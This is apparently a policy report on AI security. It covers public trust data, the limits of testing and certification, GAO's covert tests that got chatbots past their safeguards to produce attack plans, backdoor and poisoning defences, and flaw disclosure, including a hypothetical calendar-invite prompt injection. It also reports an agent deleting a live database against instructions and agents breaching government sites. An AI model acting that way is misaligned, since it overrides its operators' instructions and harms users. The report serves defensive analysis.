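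The reasons people gave help explain the result. Distrust of chatbots (42.9%) and seeing no need for them (42.5%) were almost equally common, and a guarantee doesn't make a chatbot more useful. Yet the guarantee seemed least effective among the people it might have reassured. Of those who cited distrust but not lack of need, 70% would still refuse, compared with 51% of those who cited lack of need but not distrust.

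F-Secure also reports that the guarantee would make 33% of the second group more likely to use chatbots, compared with 25% of the first. With just over 70 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in refusals is less likely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from 3 to 34 percentage points.

People who distrust a company may not believe its guarantee either. They may also have objections that better security would not resolve. One respondent said nothing would make him feel better about AI because he opposed replacing human contact.

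How much scams seem to matter to people depends on the question. Only 16.1% of non-users gave scams as a reason for staying away, but when F-Secure asked which security features would matter most, detecting AI-generated scams came first with 46.1%. A company that built its product around scam detection might therefore gain fewer new users than it expected.

Research on elections suggests that reassurance can also wear off quickly. In an experiment before the 2024 US election, researchers at UC San Diego found that official videos about election security raised trust, even when viewers then saw unverified claims of fraud, but the effect was gone a week later. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that a real-world campaign among conservative voters in Texas did not raise general confidence in elections, although similar messages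 had large effects in survey experiments. The effect of a certificate that users see every time they open an app might last longer than that of a single video, but a favourable reaction in a survey is weak evidence that it would.

### Polls after the September 2026 disclosures

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into government websites and posted users' images online. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of 2,140 US adults polled from 24 to 28 September said AI was developing too quickly. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

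In February, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure. Comparing that figure with the 73% doesn't show whether the disclosures changed opinion, because the October poll asked a different question, about AI as an attacker. AP-NORC asked about the speed of development, and its summary gives no earlier result for comparison.

Even if two polls asked an identical question, a change of a few points between them could be due to chance. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.1 points (2.9 × √2). A rise from 60% to 64% would fall within that margin.

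Even a larger rise would have several possible causes. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that, at the time, AI executives were calling for a slowdown, President Trump was resisting one, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. People who followed the news closely probably heard about all of these as well as the breaches.

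Questioning the same people before and after, as Dor and colleagues did in Israel, would rule out a more worried group of respondents in the second poll as the explanation. But only an experiment could separate the effect of the breaches from that of the other news.

### Why people use what they distrust

F-Secure's survey suggests that people use chatbots even when they distrust them. Among people who used chatbots at least once a week, 83.9% were concerned about two or more problems with them. Li and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million, and by September 2026 it had about 1.2 billion a week, but these counts are weaker evidence because the users could be the people who trust it.

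One explanation is convenience. An IT professional in the experiment by Li and colleagues reported having security concerns but had seen how much manual work agents could save. People may also judge AI differently when they think of their own lives. In the October poll, 42% of Americans called AI good for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. This modest difference is consistent with the idea that people can disapprove of a technology and still find it useful.

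Some people may lack a good alternative. A pregnant woman told F-Secure that ChatGPT had answered basic questions when her doctor's office would not. About a third of users (33.9%) asked chatbots for personal advice on health, money or relationships, and 37.5% gave the lack of a reliable source as a reason for not checking answers. It is unknown how many would otherwise have gone to a doctor or financial adviser. Others, such as patients whose clinic has adopted an AI assistant, have no choice.

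Low awareness probably matters too. In the Düsseldorf survey, 42% of respondents could not pick out the hospital attack from a short list of possible local events, although it had been in the news weeks before. Surely fewer people would hear about a breach at a company that most chatbot users don't know. But awareness of a risk does not always lead to caution. Participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues rated a medical task as the most dangerous, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

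User counts also miss caution when people keep using a chatbot but limit what they use it for. In F-Secure's survey, 36.8% of those who kept to certain kinds of task, or to simple ones, checked the answers regularly, compared with 24.7% of those who used chatbots for many kinds of task. The two groups may have differed from the start, and the survey cannot show that caution caused the narrower use. Still, a breach could lead people to stop giving a chatbot their bank details but keep using it, and the weekly number of users would not change.

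### Organisations respond differently

An organisation can refuse a product that its employees would happily use. It may have security staff, legal duties and responsibility for other people's data. In January 2026, CAISI said that concerns about the security of AI agents "hinder adoption today" in US government agencies, according to Crovitz and colleagues. They add that the Department of Labor's chief AI officer has called for stronger safeguards for agents than for other AI tools. Citing the technology company Cisco, they also report that many organisations give the lack of strong security standards as a reason to delay or abandon plans for agents.

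This is the best evidence that security affects adoption, but it does not show how much. CAISI made its statement in a request for public advice on securing agents, and it was an official judgement, not a count of cancelled projects. Cisco sells security products. Crovitz and colleagues write for an institute that wants the government to adopt agents faster, and their brief also blames a risk-averse culture in government, which might slow adoption even if agents were secure.

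The concern seems to apply mainly to agents. The Pentagon uses GenAI.mil widely, so security fears have not kept AI out of government. Agencies have good reason to be warier of agents, which can do damage without anybody acting on their output. Crovitz and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a live database at the software company Replit in July 2025, against explicit instructions.

Organisations have also changed course after specific warnings and failures. For example, China restricted OpenClaw in government agencies, and OpenRouter removed three providers. These decisions are easier to connect to security than a drop in a poll, because the organisations explained them at the time. They do not show what most organisations would do, because those that make no changes after a warning rarely announce it.

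If security concerns keep an agency from using AI, a credible assurance may influence the agency more than it would the public, since many of the non-users F-Secure surveyed had no use for a chatbot anyway.

### Is more trust the right aim?

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Li and colleagues found that people who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the attack often said their trust in the system had increased, because they took the warnings as a sign that it was well made. A security certificate could mislead people in the same way if they assumed it covered dangers that nobody had tested for.

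In an invented market of 100 AI systems, 80 are secure and 20 are not. People cannot tell them apart and are willing to use 60% of each kind. The table compares two interventions, a campaign that makes every system sound safer and an honest disclosure of which systems have failed.

| | Secure systems in use | Insecure systems in use | Share of all systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48 | 12 | 60% |
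| After the reassuring campaign | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| After the honest disclosure | 44 | 4 | 48% |

The campaign put four additional insecure systems into use and the disclosure removed eight, but a poll that measured only trust in AI would count the campaign as a success and the disclosure as a failure. The campaign also had a benefit, because people gained the use of 16 additional secure systems. Whether that outweighs the harm depends on what the insecure systems can do, since four insecure agents with access to bank accounts matter more than four insecure recipe assistants.

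The disclosure also did harm by driving users away from four secure systems. The election experiment suggests that this can happen, since news of an attack on the power grid made voters doubt the vote count. *Trust at Risk* reports that political trust after the Düsseldorf attack was lowest among people who lived far away, perhaps because they had only a vague idea of what had happened.

Gomez and Shandler, who have studied the Düsseldorf attack, conclude that leaders should release more information after an attack, since people who understand its limited scope feel less dread. In the survey, those who knew the most details did feel less dread and lose less confidence. But they may have been calmer or better informed before the attack, so the details might not have reassured them. The advice also assumes that the full story is less alarming than what people imagine. If it reveals that a company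 ignored warnings for months, trust should fall, and a disclosure written to prevent that would be misleading.

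## How much can testing, standards and certification assure?

Testers who fail to break an AI system haven't proved that it is secure, although a single successful attack would prove that it isn't. Standards and certificates that rely on such tests have the same limit. The firmest assurances cover only a particular version of a system, a precisely defined kind of attack, or an action that the system has no means of taking.

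### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tester picks n inputs at random from those the system will meet in use, and each has the same unknown chance p of causing a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. Lowering that upper bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a service that handles a million requests a month could fail 100 times a month.

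A bound on failure rate estimated from random inputs does not hold against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately. If a model has a backdoor, for example, the bound would be correct for ordinary users but not for someone who knows the trigger. Testers can imitate attackers instead, but the result then covers only attacks like the ones they tried, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed.

Developers can also invalidate the bound by accident. If they fix every failure and rerun the same 300 tests until all of them pass, they have shown only that they fixed those cases. To re-establish the bound, the system would have to pass 300 new tests.

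A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because it proves that the weakness exists, however the tester found it. So even a very small test can be informative if the system fails.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators posed as ordinary users and asked for help planning an attack. They asked two platforms, chosen at random, about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid.

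All four platforms resisted at some point, for example by refusing requests, but investigators got around their safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It did not disclose the prompts or which platform produced each result. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said the products were "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

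GAO's four successes in four tests do not give a reliable success rate, because GAO chose the platforms for their popularity, tested each one once, and let its investigators keep rewording their requests until something worked. If the tests had been random trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate would be about 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not support comparisons between platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

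The tests also do not show how much the platforms would help a real attacker. Investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from theirs. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some answers contained errors, such as inaccurate maps. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work.

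Because GAO tested the models in secret, it also learned more about how the companies treat a suspicious customer than an announced test would have shown. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

By the time the report came out in November, the companies had changed their products. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the new model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. The report includes no outside verification of this claim. Replaying old requests also has the same weakness as rerunning the 300 tests, because a real attacker would reword the requests for the new model.

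### A guarantee that holds against an attacker

Randomised smoothing is one way to achieve provable robustness. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the ordinary model on all of them and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee of its kind for this method.

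The size of the guarantee depends on three numbers. The first, σ, is the strength of the noise. The others are pA, the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB, the probability of the runner-up. The system's answer cannot change as long as the attacker alters the picture by less than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so:

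R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof considers the model most vulnerable to an attack. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. With two possible answers and σ = 0.5, the original answer's probability could fall at worst from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The original answer keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, which holds for d below 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies to networks of any size.

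The system has to estimate pA and pB by sampling. The 3/n rule is safe to use here because the defender draws the random noise. If the model gives the same answer on 1,000 noisy copies, pA is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which makes R about 1.37 at the same noise level.

The distance in this guarantee is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by about 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each. The guarantee does not cover the invisible attack that fooled GoogLeNet, because changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 0.007 gives a distance of about 2.7, more than four times the limit. The attack might still fail against a smoothed model, but the proof does not guarantee that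 it will.

The guarantee also does not cover most of what attackers do to cameras and agents. A bold sticker or a turned sign usually changes the picture by far more than 0.64. Words in an email cannot shift by a small fraction of a brightness level, so the formula does not apply to prompt injection. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so smoothing can certify a wrong answer if a backdoored model confidently misreads a stop sign with a yellow square.

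Even this limited protection reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their best system for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly and guaranteed a correct answer within that radius for 49%. For a radius of 3.0, which would cover the GoogLeNet attack, the figures fell to 44% and 12%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that cover other kinds of change, as well as research on the method's limits.

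### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, who also led the work on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, wrote the proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The paper treats all guardrails, from input filters to limits on tools, as "checkers" that accept a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof they can verify.

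The main theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. The proof goes as follows:

1. The owner's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n and take the statement "every algorithm that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many algorithms of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
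3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some x, and then outputs x.
4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for the rest. For a large n it is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just accepted.
5. The checker can therefore never accept the statement for any of these prompts, although it is true of infinitely many.

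Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends this to real systems, which limit prompt length. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. He adds that nobody has the resources to test every prompt within that limit.

The proof does not fully support the conclusion. The statement that the checker cannot verify concerns the length of the algorithms that produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. The proof also uses only prompts that the policy already blocks. A system that answers only ten approved questions has a finite rule that no wording can defeat. To rule out such systems, the theorem would need another assumption, such as that the system must accept every harmless prompt.

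*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint, shows that no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. It considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI system and decides which may run. One program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is true. More generally, a method that could certify every safe program would also identify every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed to be impossible. Watching a program run will still eventually expose any forbidden action.

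This is a limit on completeness, so a gatekeeper can still refuse every unsafe program if it also turns away some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and excludes every program it must refuse. A time limit makes every case decidable, though in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program to the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases came mainly from programs designed to cause trouble, which offers little reassurance against an attacker who would design such a program.

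NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice does not depend on the theorem, and Gray Swan's contest, in which every model failed, is better evidence for it.

### What the standards require and who checks

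In December 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard based on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it too. In the US, NIST is writing a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and CAISI has begun work on standards for AI agents.

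| Standard | What it asks for | Stage | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | 13 principles, from assessing threats to disposing of data and models | Adopted | No set certifier; ETSI has a separate guide to assessing conformance |
| NIST profile | Consider AI risks under each part of the existing framework | Draft | The organisation itself |
| CAISI agent standards | No agreed requirements in January 2026 | Asking for public advice in January 2026 | No certifier |

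ETSI's principles cover the whole life of a system. Developers and operators have to track their models and data, secure their infrastructure and supply chain, document prompts, test, install updates, monitor behaviour and dispose of old models properly. Many of these are ordinary security measures, which is a strength because stolen keys and insecure servers caused most of the known thefts from AI systems. An assessor can check fairly easily whether a company keeps a list of its models and who can access them.

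"Appropriate testing" is harder to assess, because a company can keep complete records of tests that were too easy. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promises "robust assurance" and describes extensive consultation, including with national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries. Consultation can make a standard clear and acceptable to industry, but it is not evidence that systems which meet the standard are harder to attack. To test that, researchers would have to compare them with similar systems that don't meet it.

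NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI in December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the profile adds three areas to the voluntary framework: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first mainly concerns vulnerabilities in AI systems. NIST held working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 and has since renamed it, but its *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the profile as under review. Even when finished, the profile would be a guide to managing risk. A company could show customers its plan for following the guide, but would not receive a certificate for doing so.

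CAISI's work is the most relevant to hijacked agents, but in January 2026 it was the least advanced, so buyers had no agreed US test to demand from suppliers. CAISI does test models itself, but its reports give findings on particular versions and do not certify them.

### Should governments run the tests?

Most companies cannot imitate a foreign intelligence service. In a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for the US government to fund regular red-team exercises against leading AI developers. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developers' data stores and computers, while specialist firms would start from an assumed level of access and try to sabotage a model or plant a backdoor.

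The plan would begin with one or two volunteer companies, add two or three in the second year, and perhaps become compulsory for some developers in the third. It is modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. The exercise revealed serious weaknesses and led to the creation of an organization that later became US Cyber Command.

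Splitting the exercise makes sense because few people are expert in both espionage and machine learning. But it means nobody tests whether an intruder with the access the first team gained could complete the second team's attack. The organisers could test this by giving the second team exactly that access. Banerjee and Aarne would instead start the second team with full access and reduce it in later rounds, which would show how much protection a developer needs to stop the attack.

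The specialists would attack copies of the training systems, because a real attack could ruin a model that cost millions to train. Banerjee and Aarne accept that this makes the test less realistic. They are also unsure how to test attacks that poison pretraining data, because later training may remove the planted behaviour. That is a serious omission, since pretraining is the stage outsiders can reach most easily.

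They would keep the results classified and share only anonymous lessons. Secrecy protects developers from attackers who might copy the methods, but it prevents hospitals, banks and the public from using the results. The exercise would therefore improve security but give little assurance outside government. GAO found a useful compromise when it published what its investigators achieved without revealing how they did it. A government red team could go a little further and name the companies that had fixed their weaknesses.

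### Checking that a model is genuine

Banerjee and Aarne also propose checks on the model itself. Developers would record each version saved during training, along with its data sources and test results, and sign the record cryptographically. Anyone with the signed record could later detect an unauthorised change to the weights.

A signature, like a package's digital fingerprint, does not help if the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it. Banerjee and Aarne think tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to find a backdoor and recommend inspecting the weights too, although inspection is expensive and attackers can design backdoors to evade it. Attackers can also alter a model after it is loaded. Eclypsium did this in a running server's memory, so the stored file would still have matched its signature. To detect such changes, the owner would have to check the running copy repeatedly.

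Filtering the training data is another option. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if 250 poisoned documents are enough, a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned data would raise the number of poisoned tokens an attacker needs from 287,000 to about 287 million. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is still only 0.00029% of the data. They conclude that filters must be extraordinarily accurate.

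The same figures can support a more hopeful conclusion, because the filter makes the attacker do 1,000 times as much work. If Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments scales proportionally, the attacker would have to target at least 100 million pages. The defence is much weaker if the attacker can disguise the poison so that the filter catches far less than 99.9% of it, and Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which attackers did so. The calculation also assumes that the 250-document finding holds for a model far larger than any tested.

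Their proposed voluntary NIST standard would adapt RAND's three highest security levels. The lowest of the three would protect against about ten skilled people with up to $1 million, the next against about 100 people with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with close to $1 billion. A certificate based on these levels would be much clearer than a general claim to be secure. But the highest level would be hard to verify, since no assessor will spend $1 billion on a test.

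### Certifying a system that keeps changing

After certification, an AI system's supplier may replace the model, its owner may add a tool, and the system may start reading a new source of text. Attackers also learn new methods, which can make earlier test results obsolete even if nothing in the system has changed.

An honest certificate for the port authority's agent might therefore read like this invented one:

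> Between 1 and 14 March, an outside team tried 3,000 times to make version 4.2 of this agent send a file outside the port. The team knew the agent's instructions and could revise its attacks. No attempt succeeded. This result applies only to version 4.2 with the tools and permissions listed below.

It gives the number of attempts but does not state that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because future attacks may not resemble those 3,000. The port could use digital fingerprints of the weights, instructions and permissions to check that it is still running the certified version. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the port cannot take the fingerprints itself and has to rely on the supplier or an independent monitor.

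Such a certificate could soon be out of date. Suppose the supplier updates the model every week, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious weakness. After 26 weeks, the chance that at least one update has done so is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%.

Cancelling the certificate after every change would give owners a reason to delay security fixes, although NIST advises them to update continuously. A better rule would let an owner install an urgent fix at once, mark the certificate as provisional and pay for new tests within a few days. Those tests should include attacks that the developer has not seen.

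An assessor could instead certify the owner's procedures, for example that the owner tests every update, watches for attacks and can switch the agent off. Such a certificate can stay accurate as the model changes, but it is not evidence that the current version resists attack.

Certificates would stay valid longest if they covered what the surrounding software allows the agent to do. An assessor can check that the port's agent has no tool for sending anything outside the organisation and no other connection to the internet, without predicting what the model will write. Replacing the model would not affect the result, but a flaw in the software that confines the agent could, as it did with Meta Muse. If the port later gives the agent an email tool, which a simple program can detect, the certificate should lapse that day.

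## How should flaws and incidents be reported and shared?

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell its maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish. This also works for AI systems if the flaw is in the software around the model. It works less well for flaws in the model itself, which may have no complete fix and may affect many companies' products. The main US federal arrangements for sharing information about flaws are voluntary, and the law that protects companies when they share this information expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

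### The routine for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the vendor. The vendor confirms the flaw and releases a fix before anyone publishes a notice telling customers to install it. Researchers often set a deadline after which they will publish anyway, because a vendor without one has little reason to hurry. If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

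*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) describes the shared tools that support this routine. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so a hospital can check whether it runs the affected software. A companion scoring system helps the hospital decide which flaws to fix first.

Many vendors invite reports through a disclosure programme, which sets out what researchers may test. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. Some disclosure programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. This matters in the US because people have long disputed whether the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to researchers acting in good faith.

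### Where the routine fails for AI

Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence hidden in a calendar invitation can make an AI scheduling assistant send its user's contact list to a stranger about once in 20 attempts.

A vendor may have trouble confirming a reported attack that works only 5% of the time. An engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

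The flaw may also be hard to fix completely. Retraining the model might reduce the attack's success rate to one in 200 without eliminating it, so there is no clear point at which the flaw is fixed and the researcher can publish. Musser and colleagues expect owners to keep running AI systems with known flaws more often than they would ordinary software, and to limit the damage rather than remove the flaw.

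The assistant's maker may also rent the model from another company that supplies a dozen other products. Those products have different tools and settings, so the attack may work on some but not others. Models can change quickly, so the version the researcher tested may be replaced before anyone reads the report.

Even within one company, it may be unclear who should deal with a flaw. The security team may see no break-in, while the safety team, which handles harmful content, may see nothing harmful in the model's output. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make facial recognition harder.

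Participants in a 2022 workshop considered existing cybersecurity processes broad enough for many AI flaws and saw no need for a separate system. The scheduling example suggests they were right, if vendors accept a success rate as proof, treat a reduction in harm as progress and tell the other companies that use the model.

### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, published for nine AI categories. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines, and found 168 policies. Where a policy mentioned AI flaws, they also looked at older versions to see when it had changed.

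In one study, 36% of the companies had no public way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly addressed AI security. Companies that provide models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws or products and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

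The policies that mentioned AI differed in which flaws they accepted.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because a complete fix may not be feasible. The first reason makes sense for a user who gets a chatbot to swear, but not for the hackers who jailbroke Claude Code to break into other organisations. The second is a weak reason to refuse a report, because an owner who can't remove a flaw can still limit the damage. Google does have a separate channel for reports of abuse. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, which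 might rule out the scheduling attack.

Companies that accept reports of AI flaws generally take them as seriously as other flaws. Of 33 bug bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

Published policies do not show how companies treat the reports they receive. A company that never mentions AI might still accept the scheduling attack as an ordinary data leak, so the 18% probably understates how many would act on it. Piao and colleagues also classify 103 companies as "restrictive", but 96 of these must be the companies with no channel. Some of those may be young firms that have not set one up rather than firms that object to AI reports. The data end in August 2025, and companies had updated their policies frequently over the previous two years, so the figures may now be out of date.

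### One report for many recipients

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single form for reporting AI flaws. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem, which confused even experienced researchers. The team found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

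After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they built an open-source reporting system. The researcher who found the scheduling flaw could use it as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions. The flaw has not yet caused harm, someone with bad intent could use it, and it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If it did, she would receive guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal.
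2. Her answers bring up questions about malicious use. She fills in the six required fields and adds the model's version, the product she tested and her results, ten successes in 200 attempts.
3. The system suggests recipients based on the model she named. She chooses the model's developer, the assistant's maker and CERT. She leaves out the public incident databases because there is no fix yet.
4. The system creates a report that the recipients' software can process and sends it to all three. She keeps a copy, but FLARE-AI does not store one.

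The assistant's maker could respond first, by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends any contacts. The model's developer could work on retraining the model while CERT warned the makers of other products. But someone would have to identify which products use it, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work.

FLARE-AI would save researchers from filling in several forms, but it is unclear whether it would get flaws fixed sooner. So far the evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Their comments improved the form, but the sessions did not measure how quickly vendors responded, which Longpre and colleagues list as a question for later research. Easier reporting could also slow vendors down if it brings in more reports than they can check. And a vendor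 that considers jailbreaks outside its policy can ignore a report about one, however well written.

### What became of the 2023 recommendations

Georgetown's CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center organised the 2022 workshop, which brought together security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and government officials. Musser and colleagues published its 11 recommendations in April 2023. The table compares those recommendations with later developments.

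| Recommendation | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manage security risks throughout an AI system's life | Partial: NIST and ETSI offer voluntary guidance |
| Extend existing cybersecurity processes to AI flaws | Partial: CERT, CISA and MITRE have begun to, but few vendors' policies mention AI |
| Consult researchers who study bias and robustness | Unclear |
| Share information about threats | Partial: CISA has a playbook, but a planned AI centre had no launch date |
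| Build security into every stage of development | Unclear |
| Be open about the use and limits of high-risk systems | Unclear |
| Have US agencies explain how AI security fits their rules | Partial: CISA and others have issued guidance for operational technology |
| Leave anti-hacking laws unchanged for now | Apparently followed: the main proposals in Congress concern sharing and investigations |
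| Bring AI-attack researchers and security specialists together | Partial: FLARE-AI is one example |
| Put more public research effort into AI security | Partial: CAISI studies agent hijacking |
| Provide government test beds or audits, not just standards | Partial: CAISI and GAO have tested models but do not certify them |

Many of these recommendations are easy to adopt in part, because they ask people to consult, collaborate or experiment. The last recommendation is the most demanding, and the US government has made visible progress on it. Progress on information sharing has been more clearly disappointing. Participants from industry and government said in 2022 that they would benefit from regular exchanges about attacks but had no trusted forum, and the US government was still planning such a forum years later.

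### The US playbook, AI centre and clearinghouse

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape it through two exercises. The playbook also explains what CISA may do with the information it receives, which should reassure companies that are unsure whether to share.

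The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Such centres let companies exchange warnings and brief the government. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first that does not serve a particular sector such as banking or energy. The plan also directed agencies to prioritise sharing AI vulnerability information with companies. Layoffs at CISA raised doubts about whether the agency could manage the centre.

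Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later said that agencies were reviewing a draft plan for the centre but had no timetable for it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed to set up a rival group. That aim is sensible, but a long delay could also lead companies to set one up.

The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026, under an executive order on advanced AI signed on 2 June. PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026) reports that it uses AI models to find, check and rank software vulnerabilities, and gives organisations information they can use to fix them. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates fixes and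 does not order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

Gold Eagle uses AI but does not focus on the security of AI systems, though it often comes up in discussions of that topic. It could handle a flaw in the software around a model, such as the one that let a web page alter models in Nvidia's NemoClaw. It is poorly suited to the scheduling attack, which exploits how the model interprets text, because it emphasizes patches.

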